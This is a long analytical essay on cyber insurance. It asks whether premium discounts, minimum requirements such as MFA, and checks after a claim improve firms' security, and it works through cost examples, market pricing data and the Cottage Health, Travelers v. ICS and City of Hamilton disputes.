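The full 25% discount is harder to judge. If half of the premium covers expected claims, as in the $16,000 example, an insurer that gives a 25% discount breaks even only if the firm's expected claims are half those of other firms. That could be true of a firm with every control on the list, since firms with the six easy measures in Woods and Seymour's review reported attacks about half as often as firms overall. But that survey counted attacks rather than insured losses.

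The 25% figure dates back to at least 1997. According to a getAbstract book summary, AIG that year offered a policy against the risks of online business, with premiums from $2,500 a year and 25% off for firms with a certificate from the National Computer Security Association. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, still describes discounts of up to 25% as routine for firms with excellent security, including MFA, endpoint detection and good backups. Attacks and defences changed enormously over that period, so the steady figure looks more like a convention, perhaps copied between insurers, than the result of repeated measurement.

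The filings in both studies also date from before the ransomware losses of 2019 to 2021, when insurers rewrote many of their questions. Insurers may have rewritten their security factors too, so the 43% of formulas that ignored security is best treated as a figure for the 2010s.

### A firewall that does not pay for itself

Whether a discount persuades a firm to adopt a control depends on what the control costs. Panda, Woods and colleagues (2019), in *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*, gathered realistic figures for a model of when insurers should check claims. The same figures can be used to test whether a discount pays for a firewall:

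- The premium is $3,630 a year, from a Californian filing, for an information firm with revenue of $40 million and a limit of $1 million. The filing allows discounts of up to 25%, and it mentions firewalls.
- The chance of a data breach is 1.5% a year and the loss is $170,000, from a data set of more than 12,000 incidents.
- Running a firewall costs $2,960 and cuts losses by 80%, from an earlier study of security controls.

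The firm's expected loss is 1.5% × $170,000, or $2,550 a year. The firewall reduces this by 80%, or $2,040. The largest possible discount is 25% of $3,630, or about $908. Both amounts are less than the firewall's $2,960 cost.

The split between firm and insurer depends on how much of the loss the policy covers. Panda and colleagues assume that it covers everything, but real policies cover less. Pain and Romanosky report that payouts cover nearly 70% of an incident's cost for small and medium-sized policyholders. The table compares a firm without insurance, one with full cover and one whose policy pays 70% of the loss.

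| Yearly value of the firewall | No insurance | Full cover | 70% cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower losses for the firm | $2,040 | $0 | $612 |
| Discount of 25% | $0 | $908 | $908 |
| Total for the firm | $2,040 | $908 | $1,520 |
| Firm's shortfall against the $2,960 cost | $920 | $2,052 | $1,440 |
| Insurer's gain after the discount | $0 | $1,132 | $520 |

The firm with full cover has the weakest financial incentive to buy the firewall, even with the discount. This is an example of moral hazard, because insurance reduces the firm's incentive to be careful by $2,040 and the discount restores less than half of that.

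A larger discount would not make the firewall worth buying. In each column, the gains of the firm and the insurer add up to $2,040, because a discount only moves money between them. Even if the insurer passed on all its savings, the firm would still be $920 short. A discount can persuade a firm to buy a control that is worth its cost to the firm and insurer together, but an insurer can't afford to pay for a control that isn't worth its cost unless it also protects the insurer's other clients.

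The result is sensitive to the inputs. The $170,000 is a median, but an expected loss should use the average, which is higher because a few breaches cost far more than the rest. The firewall would pay for itself if the average loss were above about $247,000. Average claims for 2025 were $116,000 at Coalition and $221,000 at At-Bay. If those payments covered 70% of the losses, the full losses would average about $166,000 and $316,000, and the firewall would be worth buying on At-Bay's figures but not on Coalition's.

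Other inputs probably overstate the firewall's savings. An earlier study by Romanosky, which Woods cites, found yearly incident rates below 0.3% in most industries. At 0.3%, the firewall would save only $408. However, that study could count only known incidents, and Coalition's 2025 claim frequency of 1.54% is very close to the rate in the example. The 80% reduction is also far larger than any that questionnaire studies have found for MFA. If the firewall cut losses by 31%, the gap between firms with and without MFA in Marsh McLennan's data, it would save $791 in total, so the insurer would lose money on a $908 discount.

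### Why the discount stays small

The table shows one reason insurers don't offer larger discounts. An insurer saves only on the losses it would have paid, so with 70% cover, the firewall is worth $1,428 to it. That is the ceiling for the discount, and the insurer has good reasons to stay well below it. It doesn't know whether the control works as well as the study found or whether the firm will keep it running, and it would like to keep some of the saving.

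Underwriters also judge a firm's security as a whole, according to Woods and Moore's nine interviews at Lloyd's. One underwriter said that keeping good logs of network activity would not earn a firm anything like a 10% discount. Another said that certification to a security standard led to a discount, but not a massive one. A third had seen discounts for IT security shrink because more of the problems now came from procedures.

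In a longer account of the interviews, Woods reports that many technical controls might not affect the price, though they might make an underwriter more willing to offer cover. One underwriter considered the number of personal records a firm holds the most important piece of information, and three others ranked it among the most important. Several tried to assess the applicant's "security culture". One asked for the security chief's CV, and compared this to wanting to see the pilot's CV when insuring a single plane. Installing a new security product changes neither the number of records nor the security chief, so an underwriter who judges firms by these factors has little reason to change the price.

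The pattern also appears outside London. Woods and Moore also draw on interviews with 15 insurance professionals in Sweden, which suggested that security controls do lead to discounts. But some of the insurers did not offer discounts in practice, and one view was that discounts suited larger clients better.

Insurers can also see the benefit of spending after an attack more easily than the benefit of spending before one. All nine Lloyd's underwriters thought the specialists insurers send to help a client after an incident reduced losses. When a lawyer or an investigator limits the damage, the insurer can compare the final bill with what it might have been, but it never learns which clients' firewalls saved it money by stopping an attack.

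Charging more for bad security can discourage clients from accepting help. Many insurers offer services that look for weaknesses before an attack, but Pain and Romanosky found that policyholders often neglect them, partly because they worry that the information they share will affect their price or cover later. An insurer that wants clients to reveal their weaknesses has to convince them that it won't raise their premium for every one it finds.

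### What a small discount can still do

A discount that covers only part of a control's cost can still persuade a firm that was already close to buying it. In the example with 70% cover, the firm gains $612 from the firewall before any discount and $1,520 with the full one. A firm that weighs the costs sensibly would pay up to $612 for an equally effective control without the discount and up to $1,520 with it, so the discount changes its decision if the control costs between those amounts.

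That range narrows quickly as the discount gets smaller. If the control is one of ten that the insurer asks about, its discount is about 5%, or $182, and matters only for controls that cost between $612 and $794 a year. Woods and Moore accept that discounts provide an incentive "at the margin", which is a fair description of such a narrow range.

Losses that the policy doesn't cover give a firm its own reason to adopt a control. After a breach, customers may leave, managers may lose weeks of work, and a large loss may exceed the policy's limit. The deductible adds to this reason, because the firm pays the first part of every loss. A firm that stands to lose more itself is more likely to be close to buying the control, so a small discount is more likely to persuade it. But many such firms will already have the control. Woods and Moore compare a discount for them to a cinema's cheap tickets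 for students, which reward people for being students but hardly persuade anyone to enrol.

The comparison is apt if firms choose their security carefully, but many don't. Pain and Romanosky argue that many companies underinvest, since attackers still succeed with phishing, weak passwords and unpatched software, and growth in security budgets has slowed. A firm that has never worked out what a breach would cost might respond to even a small discount for MFA on its insurance quotation. The discount gives the IT manager an argument to take to the finance director, and it singles out one control from a long list.

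This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happens often. When Woods and Moore wrote, they knew of no evidence that premium discounts directly improved security. The filings can't supply it because they record what insurers offered, not how firms responded. An insurer could find out by offering the discount to a random half of its clients that lack the control, then counting how many in each half adopt the control by renewal. This trial would need far fewer firms than one that counts claims. If 10% of firms adopted the control without the offer and 15% did with it, about 700 firms in each half would be enough.

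*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends larger differences in price and cites nuclear insurers, whose premiums have long varied by up to about 40% depending on engineering safety reports. An insurer can defend a wide range when engineers have assessed the plant. Cyber underwriters who rely on a form have less evidence, and for most controls a 40% discount would cost them more than they saved. Insurers can influence firms more by refusing cover than by changing the price, since a firm that can't get cover loses much more than $908.

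## Minimum requirements, competition, and whether firms became more secure

Ransomware losses between 2019 and 2021 were too large for insurers to correct with small discounts. Insurers raised prices for most clients and turned some security controls into minimum requirements, which a firm must meet to get cover at any price.

### From discounts to refusals

From 2019, firms increasingly needed Marsh's 12 key controls to find an insurer. These include MFA, endpoint detection, tested backups, tight management of administrator accounts, and email filtering. In Pain and Romanosky's report, Rishi Baviskar of Allianz says the insurer turned away a financial company with inadequate protection for its computers and network, and an airport with no MFA for remote access, weak backups and little oversight of its suppliers.

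Insurers put stricter MFA questions on application forms from 2021 onwards, which gives a rough idea of how fast the requirement spread. By 2025, nearly every firm in Marsh McLennan's data had MFA. No regulator or broker seems to publish how many insurers required it each year, or how many applicants they refused.

Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, whose results Pain and Romanosky include, found signs that insurers used security answers more to choose clients than to set premiums. Ning's data came from one of the largest insurance brokers and showed which firms intended to apply for cover in 2021 and 2022 and which got it. A firm's score on the broker's security questionnaire helped predict whether it got cover, while its size and its score from an outside security company did not. Among small firms, the outside score had no meaningful effect on the premium either. Insurers limited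 their exposure mainly by capping the amount of cover they sold, especially to large firms.

### The hard market and the soft market

In a hard market, insurance cover is scarce and expensive, and in a soft market it is plentiful and cheap. Marsh tracks this cycle with a quarterly index of how much its clients' prices have changed over a year. According to Insurance Insider US's *Marsh US pricing index rises by 14% in Q3*, American cyber prices rose 96% in the third quarter of 2021, while commercial insurance prices as a whole rose 14%. The cyber increase was the largest since 2015, up from 56% one quarter earlier.

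A 96% rise takes the invented firm's premium from $16,000 to $31,360. Even if the firm had earned the full 25% security discount that year, it would have paid $23,520, or 47% more than before. Changes in the market therefore hid any reward for better security. Falling prices hide it too, because a firm that does nothing about its security also gets a cheaper renewal.

The table shows the American market over the whole cycle. The figures up to 2024 come from the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) and those for 2025 from Hinton. The last column is premiums divided by the number of policies.

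| Year | Premiums of US insurers | Policies in force | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.25 billion | 3.31 million | $680 |
| 2020 | $2.77 billion | 4.02 million | $690 |
| 2021 | $4.80 billion | 3.75 million | $1,280 |
| 2022 | $7.24 billion | 3.91 million | $1,850 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,660 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,620 |
| 2025 | $7.46 billion | 5.84 million | $1,280 |

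In 2021 premiums rose by 73% while the number of policies fell by about 270,000. Some firms probably lost cover because they failed to meet a requirement. Others may have found the price too high, or their insurer may have dropped cyber cover from a wider business policy, so the fall doesn't show how many firms insurers refused.

The drop in 2025 exaggerates how much cheaper cover became, because the number of endorsements, which cost very little, rose by 53.8%. The average premium for primary policies, the main stand-alone kind, is a fairer comparison. It fell by about 9%, from roughly $2,530 to $2,300, and some of that drop may reflect smaller firms buying cover for the first time.

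*Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that cyber insurance prices worldwide fell 4% in the third quarter of 2026 and have fallen every quarter since the third quarter of 2023. Prices in the United States were flat in the third quarter of 2026, after a run of falls. Sources disagree about when the American falls began. The NAIC, citing Marsh, dates the first to the end of 2024, but the rating agency AM Best counts eight consecutive quarters of cuts up to early 2026, which would put the first in the spring of 2024.

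Higher prices brought the loss ratio down. The American Academy of Actuaries put it at 56% for stand-alone policies in 2020, and by 2024 the ratio for all cyber policies was 48.7%. It rose to 53% in 2025, and Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that AM Best expects insurers to struggle to reverse the rise while prices keep falling. Prices had gone up immediately after the ransomware surge, but Christopher Graham, an AM Best analyst quoted by Reinsurance News, pointed out that this time losses were rising while prices were still falling.

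### Why a requirement needs less data than a discount

An insurer has to know how much riskier a firm is without a security control to set a discount or surcharge, but it can justify refusing coverage if it knows only that the firm is too risky for the price it can charge.

The invented firm pays a premium of $16,000, of which $5,000 goes on staff and commission. That leaves $11,000 for claims, and a firm with normal security has an expected loss of $8,000. An insurer that charges the same premium to a firm without the control loses money on average if that firm's expected loss is above $11,000, which is 1.375 times the normal level. It would therefore lose money whether lacking the control multiplies the expected loss by 2 or by 5.

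Exposed remote desktops show the difference. Coalition's 2026 figures put firms that have them at 3 to 8 times the normal claim rate. For the invented firm, that means an expected loss between $24,000 and $64,000, and a fair premium between $32,000 and $72,000. The insurer can't tell where in that range the fair premium falls, and it could lose tens of thousands of dollars a year by guessing wrong. But refusing cover until the firm closes the remote desktop is the right decision at both ends of the range.

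The insurer may also be unable to charge a risky firm enough. In the Californian filings, security typically moved the premium by 25% at most. A 25% surcharge raises the invented firm's premium to $20,000, which covers an expected loss of up to $15,000, or 1.9 times the normal level. If a firm's expected loss is higher than that, an insurer bound by the formula must either lose money on the firm or turn it away. Insurance Portal's *Non affirmative coverage a growing regulatory concern* reports that international supervisors still find it particularly difficult to price cyber cover with limited historical data, so fine adjustments remain hard to justify.

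A requirement can still be a mistake when the evidence for it is weak. At Marsh McLennan's score of 1.44, a firm without MFA would have an expected loss of $11,520, just above the $11,000 line. If the true ratio were 1.3, the expected loss would be $10,400, and an insurer that refused such firms would be turning away profitable customers. The estimate for exposed devices could be too high by a much larger margin before refusing those firms became a mistake.

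A firm also has a stronger reason to improve its security when an insurer refuses cover than when it adds a surcharge. Pain and Romanosky note that some companies buy cyber cover only because a customer's contract requires it. If such a supplier can't get cover, it may lose the customer, which would cost it far more than any surcharge.

The drawback of a minimum requirement is that a firm gains nothing by exceeding it, and a firm that falls just short is treated the same as one with no security at all.

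### What happens when nearly every firm complies

A requirement removes fewer risky firms as more applicants already meet it. At the illustrative claim rates from earlier, 1.39% with MFA and 2% without, an insurer whose applicants are split equally would cut its average claim rate from 1.70% to 1.39% by requiring MFA. If 95% of applicants already have it, the average falls only from 1.42% to 1.39%. This smaller reduction is another result of the weakening signal in Marsh McLennan's data. The requirement still has some use because it discourages firms from switching MFA off.

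An insurer that wants to keep sorting firms by risk has to ask for something stricter, such as phishing-resistant MFA. But Marsh found that firms with phishing-resistant MFA were only 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with ordinary MFA. If claims follow the same pattern, a firm with ordinary MFA has an expected loss of about $8,800, well below the $11,000 at which the insurer starts to lose money. The insurer would lose a profitable client by refusing that firm, so the evidence supports asking about phishing-resistant MFA, and perhaps offering a small discount for it, but not yet requiring it.

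### When a competitor asks for less

Whether a requirement is profitable for an insurer also depends on what other insurers do. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients like the invented firm, and 100 of them lack MFA. It earns a margin of $3,000 a year on each firm with MFA and loses $520 a year on each firm without it. The table shows what might happen if the insurer made MFA compulsory, assuming that MFA causes the whole difference in risk between the two groups. The numbers of firms that leave or comply are invented.

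| | Other insurers require MFA too | Other insurers don't |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 firms without MFA | 80 install it, 20 go without cover | All 100 switch insurer |
| The 900 firms with MFA | All stay | 20 leave to avoid the extra questions |
| Change in the insurer's yearly margin | Up $292,000 | Down $8,000 |

Nearly all the gain comes from firms that install MFA and remain as clients. If MFA caused only half of the difference in risk, the gain would still be about $151,000. But a firm has little reason to install MFA when its broker can find an insurer that doesn't require it. An insurer that is alone in requiring MFA loses some unprofitable clients and a few profitable ones, and has no effect on any firm's security.

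In 2020 and 2021 insurers had similar losses, so most of them tightened their requirements at the same time, and a firm refused by one insurer had few alternatives. This gave brokers good reason to prepare their clients, and Marsh gave firms a list of 12 controls that underwriters would look for. In a soft market, brokers have more freedom to steer clients towards the least demanding insurer, as Woods and Moore described.

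The market has softened most in Britain. Dyson (2026) reports that prices there fell by 7% on average in the first quarter of 2026, by 12% for mid-sized firms, and by 19% for firms with revenues between £1 billion and £5 billion. Serena France-Hayhurst of Marsh, who places cyber policies, called the market "a bit of a bloodbath" and said that insurers were competing hardest for first-time buyers. These firms have never had to meet a cyber insurer's requirements, so strict requirements could change their security practices the most.

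Reinsurers might be able to stop insurers from undercutting one another's requirements. The NAIC cites research finding that insurers passed 50 to 65% of the world's cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2022, and that five reinsurers wrote about 62% of that business. If those five insisted on the same minimum controls, an insurer that wanted to ask for less would struggle to find reinsurance. Reinsurers already ask insurers for more detailed data about their clients, but this falls far short of requiring a common set of controls.

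### Have the requirements loosened?

Prices have fallen for three years, but the evidence is mixed on whether requirements have fallen too. The written questions have become stricter. Tokio Marine HCC's 2026 form asks about MFA in more places than its 2021 form did. IOA, an American broker, says firms with solid security can easily get as much cover as they need, which suggests insurers still look at security first. Hemenway reports that underwriters looked especially closely at cyber risks linked to AI, suppliers, privacy and ransomware in the third quarter of 2026.

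However, an insurer can keep a question on the form and accept weaker answers. Vanessa Leemans of the insurer AXA XL told Dyson that her company still declined some risks, but she said this was because the price was inadequate. Insurers also have an interest in appearing disciplined. Christopher Burgess of Markel, another insurer, described cover as "broader than ever", so firms now get more protection for less money, whatever they have to do to qualify.

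The growth of endorsements may have lowered the average standard without any insurer changing its form, because endorsements bring in too little premium to pay for many questions about security. Hinton reports that the loss ratio on endorsements nearly doubled in 2025, from 10.2% to 19.1%, which is still very low. If asking fewer questions has let in much riskier firms, that hasn't yet made endorsements unprofitable.

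The loss ratio on primary policies rose by about 8 points in 2025, to 57%. If claims per policy had stayed the same, a 9% fall in the average premium would have raised the ratio from 49% to about 54%. The other three points could come from looser requirements, more active attackers or a few large claims. A single insurer's results are harder to interpret. The Starr group's loss ratio fell from 96% in 2024 to under 4% in 2025, which is far too large a change to be explained by any change in the questions it asks applicants.

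A more direct test would be to send the same application, from a firm without MFA for remote access, to twenty insurers every year and count how many offer cover. Brokers could do this easily with a client's permission. Without such a count, the forms suggest that requirements have held for firms that buy stand-alone policies, but there is little evidence about other firms.

S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes a scenario in which insurers keep charging too little, suffer years of losses, and then have to raise prices sharply, offer less cover and demand more from applicants, as in 2021. In that case, firms would feel the strongest pressure to improve their security only after many of them had already been attacked.

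### What firms say insurance made them do

Most of the evidence that insurance improved security comes from surveys, and Pain and Romanosky have collected the main ones. The security company Delinea found that about 96% of firms had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, another security company, 76% said they had spent more on security to apply for insurance. At-Bay commissioned a survey in which more than 70% of respondents called cyber cover important or critical to their company and reported spending more on security over the past year.

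All three companies sell security products or insurance. The surveys also measure spending rather than security, and a firm that buys a product may set it up badly or install it on only half its computers. Firms that say they spent money "in order to" get insurance may have been planning the purchase anyway and used the application form to get it approved. Even then, the form could have brought the purchase forward, which would help if an attack came before the planned date.

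The report comes from the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies, and employees of insurers wrote several of its boxes. The insurer Resilience supplied the report's six case studies of clients that improved or recovered, and an insurer is unlikely to choose a client that ignored its advice. However, the report is more critical than its origin would suggest. Romanosky, who works at the research organisation RAND, and Pain conclude that insurers still struggle to tell firms apart by risk and that the promise of a stronger role for insurance in security "is yet to be fully realised".

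The report's evidence on insurers' advice and services is weaker than its evidence on requirements. In a survey for the insurer QBE, 32.5% of respondents did not know that their policy came with free help to reduce their risk. The broker Howden found that 35% of insured firms thought such services improved their ability to respond to an attack, compared with 15% of uninsured firms. The gap favours insurance, but about two-thirds of insured firms didn't report a benefit.

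Ning's study gives a more independent result. It found no evidence that firms' security scores fell or that their chance of an incident rose after they bought insurance. Insurance therefore does not seem to have created moral hazard, but this result does not show that firms became more secure.

### The argument that insurers' services are symbolic

Shauhin Talesh, a professor of law and sociology at the University of California, Irvine, reaches a much harsher verdict. Talesh, in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025), draws on interviews, observation and an analysis of the industry's documents. He argues that insurers have become regulators in practice and have failed at it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

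1. American privacy law is a patchwork of vague federal and state rules, and government oversight is weak.
2. Insurers fill the gap by selling cover together with services meant to prevent and respond to attacks.
3. With security companies as partners, they flood the market with technical tools and establish the idea that every policyholder needs them.
4. Regulators and rating agencies come to accept these practices as good security, without evidence that they work.

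Talesh concludes that the services look legitimate to the public and to buyers but don't improve firms' security, which makes them "largely symbolic".

Delinea's 96% fits Talesh's account as well as the insurers'. If firms buy a security product because insurers expect one, nearly all of them will have bought one, whether or not it protects them. Woods and Seymour's finding also supports Talesh's account. They found that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control, so an insurer that accepts a purchase as proof of security rewards firms for having the control rather than for implementing it well.

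Talesh's argument is weaker when applied to specific requirements. Meyer and colleagues found that MFA stops nearly all attackers who already have the right password, so a firm that turns it on only to satisfy an underwriter still gains real protection. The same is true of a firm that closes an exposed remote desktop. Some of the research also predates insurers' stricter requirements, because the book grew out of articles that Talesh published from 2018 onwards.

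Talesh also points to continuing breaches, including more than 4,100 publicly disclosed ones in 2021, and says that most organisations remain unprepared. But breaches could have risen even if insurers had helped, because attackers were becoming more numerous and better organised. Judging the effect of insurance requires knowing how many breaches there would have been without it, and neither side can show that.

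### What claims since 2021 can tell

Cyber insurance claims in the United States rose in 2024 and 2025, though they might have fallen if requirements had made firms much safer. The NAIC reports almost 40% more claims in 2024, while the number of policies stayed flat. In 2025 claims rose by 20% and policies by 33%, so claims per policy fell, but most of the new policies were endorsements, which produce few claims.

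The lower loss ratio after 2021 does not show better security either. Premium per policy was about 2.3 times as high in 2024 as in 2020, while the loss ratio fell only from 56% to 48.7%, which implies that the cost of claims per policy roughly doubled. The comparison is rough, because the 2020 ratio covers only stand-alone policies and the mix of policies changed. Still, higher prices alone can account for insurers' return to profit.

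Some figures are more encouraging. Average ransom payments by the American clients of the broker Aon fell 77% in 2024, which the NAIC's report attributes to better controls and better negotiation. CRC Group's *2026 Cyber + Technology State of the Market at a Glance* (2026) lists improved security among insured firms as one reason cover is cheap. CRC, a broker, also credits insurers' ample capital and increased reinsurance, neither of which depends on how secure firms are.

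Claims data from large companies show why such numbers are hard to interpret. According to Hinton, Chubb's clients with revenues of at least $1 billion made about 15 claims per 100 policies in 2024 and about 10 in 2025, while the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. The expected loss per policy therefore rose by a third, from $330,000 to $440,000, even though claims were less frequent. Better controls may have stopped the simpler attacks and left the expensive ones, or the firms may have stopped reporting small incidents.

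Insurers' requirements can't influence firms that never apply for cover. The same article cites an estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, and most small and medium-sized firms still have no cover. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (2026), a paper from BIS, which serves the world's central banks, says only that cyber insurance "has the potential" to make firms more resilient.

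### Other reasons firms adopted the controls

Even where adoption clearly rose, insurers were only one of several pressures on firms.

New York's financial regulator began requiring banks and insurers to use MFA for remote access in 2018. In 2023 a federal rule set a similar requirement for mortgage brokers, car dealers that arrange loans, and other lenders outside banking. These rules cover only some industries, so they can't explain why manufacturers, for example, adopted MFA.

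Vendor defaults could explain much of the rise in MFA, particularly among small firms. From late 2019 Microsoft switched on basic security settings, including MFA, for new business customers of its login service, so a firm that signed up after that had MFA unless somebody turned it off. Defaults could explain less of the rise in endpoint detection or separate backups, which a firm usually has to buy and set up.

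**Fear of ransomware.** In 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline. The attackers got in through an old VPN account that had no MFA. Finance directors who read about the attack could understand the risk without an insurer explaining it.

All of these pressures grew between 2018 and 2023, when insurers were also tightening their requirements, so a chart of adoption over time can't separate their effects from those of the requirements. Comparing insured firms with uninsured ones is little better, because Ning found that firms more aware of their own risk were more likely to apply for cover.

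Insurers probably did speed up the adoption of MFA and a few other controls among firms that bought stand-alone policies in 2021 and 2022. A firm that needed cover had to have those controls by a particular date, and few insurers were lenient. It is much less certain that this reduced losses, or that insurers are still improving firms' security now that cover is cheap.

Renewal dates could be used to test whether insurers' requirements led firms to adopt MFA. Policies come up for renewal throughout the year, so the new requirements reached some firms in January 2021 and similar firms only that December. A broker that knows when each client's policy renews and when the client switched on MFA could check whether adoption jumped in the weeks before renewal. A jump would suggest that insurers caused it, because the timing of laws, default settings and news of attacks doesn't depend on when a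 firm's policy expires.

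## False answers and checks after a loss

When a firm answers yes to a question about MFA, the insurer usually issues the policy without checking the firm's login settings. A false statement in an application is called a misrepresentation, and insurers tend to discover one only when the firm makes a claim and investigators examine its systems. By then the insurer may have given a discount for a control that didn't exist, and it faces a claim many times larger than the premium.

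### Why insurers wait for a claim

Panda and colleagues interviewed nine underwriters in Britain. Eight relied on application forms and seven on phone calls, while three used external audits and one used audits at the client's premises. Audits are uncommon mainly because of their cost. Panda and colleagues collected quotations for a security audit that ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, while the firm in their example pays a premium of $3,630.

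Auditing 1,000 such firms before selling to them would cost at least $5 million, more than their combined premiums of $3.63 million. At a 1.5% yearly chance of a breach, about 15 of the firms would make a claim, and auditing only those would cost as little as $75,000. An early audit can also go out of date, because a firm can pass it in January and switch off a control in March.

But an insurer that checks only after a loss learns nothing about the other 985 firms, so a firm that lies and has no breach keeps its discount every year.

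### Deny, cancel or pay

An insurer that discovers a false answer after a loss has three options.

The insurer can deny the claim and leave the policy in force. To deny it, the insurer usually relies on an exclusion, which is a clause listing losses it won't pay for, or on a condition that the firm must keep its reported controls running.

An insurer that discovers a false answer on an application can cancel the policy from its start, which lawyers call rescission. The insurer returns the premium, and the law treats the policy as if it had never existed. The broker Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application* explains that American law generally allows this when the false statement was material, meaning it mattered to the risk the insurer took on. A court would ask whether the underwriter would have accepted the firm if it had known the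 truth. An innocent mistake can be enough, and the statement need not be related to the loss. A firm that misreported its MFA could therefore lose its cover for a forged invoice that a clerk paid by mistake.

An insurer can prove materiality more easily for a minimum requirement than for a discount. If it refuses every firm without MFA, a firm's false claim to have MFA clearly changed its decision. If it only takes 5% off the price for MFA, it would have sold the policy anyway for slightly more, and the firm can argue that the false answer hardly mattered.

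Finally, the insurer can pay, sometimes while reserving the right to ask for the money back. Paying this way lets the client continue responding to the incident while the two sides argue. Columbia Casualty, part of the insurance group CNA, did this in the first well-known dispute of this kind.

### Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health

Cottage Health runs hospitals in Southern California. In late 2013, a server holding its patients' records allowed anonymous access, and the records turned up in Google searches. Patients sued, alleging that the breach exposed about 32,500 people's records. According to Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016), the insurer paid $4.125 million to settle the lawsuit, more than $168,000 to defend it, and more than $860,000 to respond to the breach. It then asked a federal court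 to cancel the policy from its start and make Cottage repay the full amount, more than $5.15 million.

Columbia compared Cottage's answers on the application with what its investigation had found:

| What Cottage reported | What Columbia alleged |
|---|---|
| It checked for patches weekly and installed them within 30 days | Some software was so old that no patches existed for it |
| It replaced factory default settings | Default settings had allowed anonymous access since the installation of the server's operating system |
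| It could detect unauthorized access and tracked changes to its network | It had no vulnerability scanner |
| It reassessed threats at least once a year | It did not regularly assess risks, and reviewed its policies every three years |
| It audited suppliers that held sensitive data every year | It gave no evidence of having audited the supplier involved in the breach |

The second row is the most damaging, because Columbia blamed the breach on that same default setting. The third is much weaker, because a vulnerability scanner looks for flaws rather than intruders, so a firm without one could still have truthfully said that it could detect unauthorized access. Old software reflects badly on the firm, but a patch would probably not have changed a setting that let anyone in.

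Columbia could use even the weaker rows because its policy excluded any loss "in any way involving" a failure to "continuously implement" the controls in the application. That turned each answer on the form into a promise for the whole year. The exclusion made exceptions for employees who bypassed a control negligently or without permission, but Columbia argued that Cottage had never had the controls. Woods and Moore note that many people thought Cottage should have negotiated these terms out of its contract.

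Columbia first sued in May 2015. The court dismissed that case in July because the policy required the two sides to try mediation or arbitration first. Business Insurance (2015) noted that the ruling did not address whether an insurer could enforce such an exclusion. Mediation failed in February 2016, and Columbia sued again in May 2016, two and a half years after the breach.

Columbia's complaint gives only one side, but the state of California later made similar allegations about Cottage. According to the state's complaint, as quoted in the Santa Barbara Independent, Cottage ran outdated software, failed to apply patches and did not reset default configurations. The state and Cottage agreed to a final judgment (California Attorney General, *Stipulation for Entry of Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, 2017). California had no interest in helping an insurer avoid a claim, so its allegations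 make Columbia's more believable, although an agreed judgment is not a finding after a trial.

### Travelers v. International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber cover in early 2022. Ransomware attackers had broken into ICS in December 2020 with an administrator's username and password, and ICS told Travelers about the attack. Travelers also had the chief executive sign a separate form attesting to the company's use of MFA (JD Supra, 2022). The policy, which Reed Smith (2022) puts at $1 million, began on 4 April.

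In May, attackers hit ICS with ransomware again. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) quotes the insurer's allegation that ICS "only used MFA to protect its firewall". Travelers refused the claim and, on 6 July, asked a federal court to cancel the policy. Seven weeks later, according to Insurance Journal (2022), ICS agreed to the cancellation. It lost cover for past, present and future claims, and each side paid its own legal costs.

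No judge decided whether ICS had lied. Dark Reading's *Cyber insurers clamp down on clients' self-attestation of security controls* reports that investigators found no MFA, but Travelers alleged that ICS had MFA in one place but not elsewhere. If Travelers was right, ICS would have struggled to defend its answer, because Travelers said the application had specifically claimed MFA for administrative or privileged access. ICS may have given up for that reason, or because a long lawsuit would have used up much of a $1 million policy.

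Travelers knew that, about 15 months before the application, an attacker had used a stolen administrator password at ICS. It could have asked for a report from the company's login system, but it asked for a signed form instead. Such a form costs an insurer almost nothing and strengthens its case if it later wants to refuse a claim, but the insurer learns nothing new from it about the firm's security.

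### The City of Hamilton

A ransomware attack hit Hamilton, Ontario, in February 2024. Recovery had cost 18.3 million Canadian dollars by July 2025, including more than $14 million for outside experts, according to CP24's *Hamilton taxpayers on the hook for full $18.3M cyberattack repair bill* (2025). City staff told councillors that the insurer had refused the city's claim because Hamilton had not fully implemented MFA.

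Global News (2025) reports that Hamilton's policy excluded any loss whose root cause was the absence of MFA. Reports of the case don't describe a false answer. Hamilton commissioned an outside review, which found the refusal consistent with the policy, and the city did not sue. The refusal is easier to defend than the one at ICS because the reviewer worked for the client rather than the insurer.

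The headline figure overstates what the missing control cost Hamilton. The city claimed $5 million, according to CHCH (2025), so it would have had to pay about $13.3 million itself even if the insurer had paid the claim in full.

Brad Clark, a Hamilton councillor quoted by it-daily, said the insurer had asked for MFA in late 2022 and that the city knew in 2023 that it did not comply. He complained that staff had not told the council. If he is right, Hamilton kept buying a policy that wouldn't cover one of the most likely kinds of attack.

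An exclusion like Hamilton's lets an insurer cover a client that lacks MFA without having to work out how much riskier that client is, because the policy excludes the losses that MFA would have prevented. The client pays for lacking MFA only if it is attacked. In theory this gives it a strong reason to install MFA, since one attack can cost it millions. But the incentive works only if the people who set the budget know about the exclusion, and by Clark's account they didn't.

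### How often insurers refuse

Nobody in these disputes says how often insurers refuse claims. In 2019 Panda and colleagues knew of one denial over security practices, the Cottage case, and inferred that most insurers never audited claims. They acknowledged that insurers might have settled other denials in private. In 2022 Lockton said it had seen insurers "increasingly" raise incorrect answers on applications. Lockton deals with many claims, but it gives no figures, and it also sells help with filling in applications.

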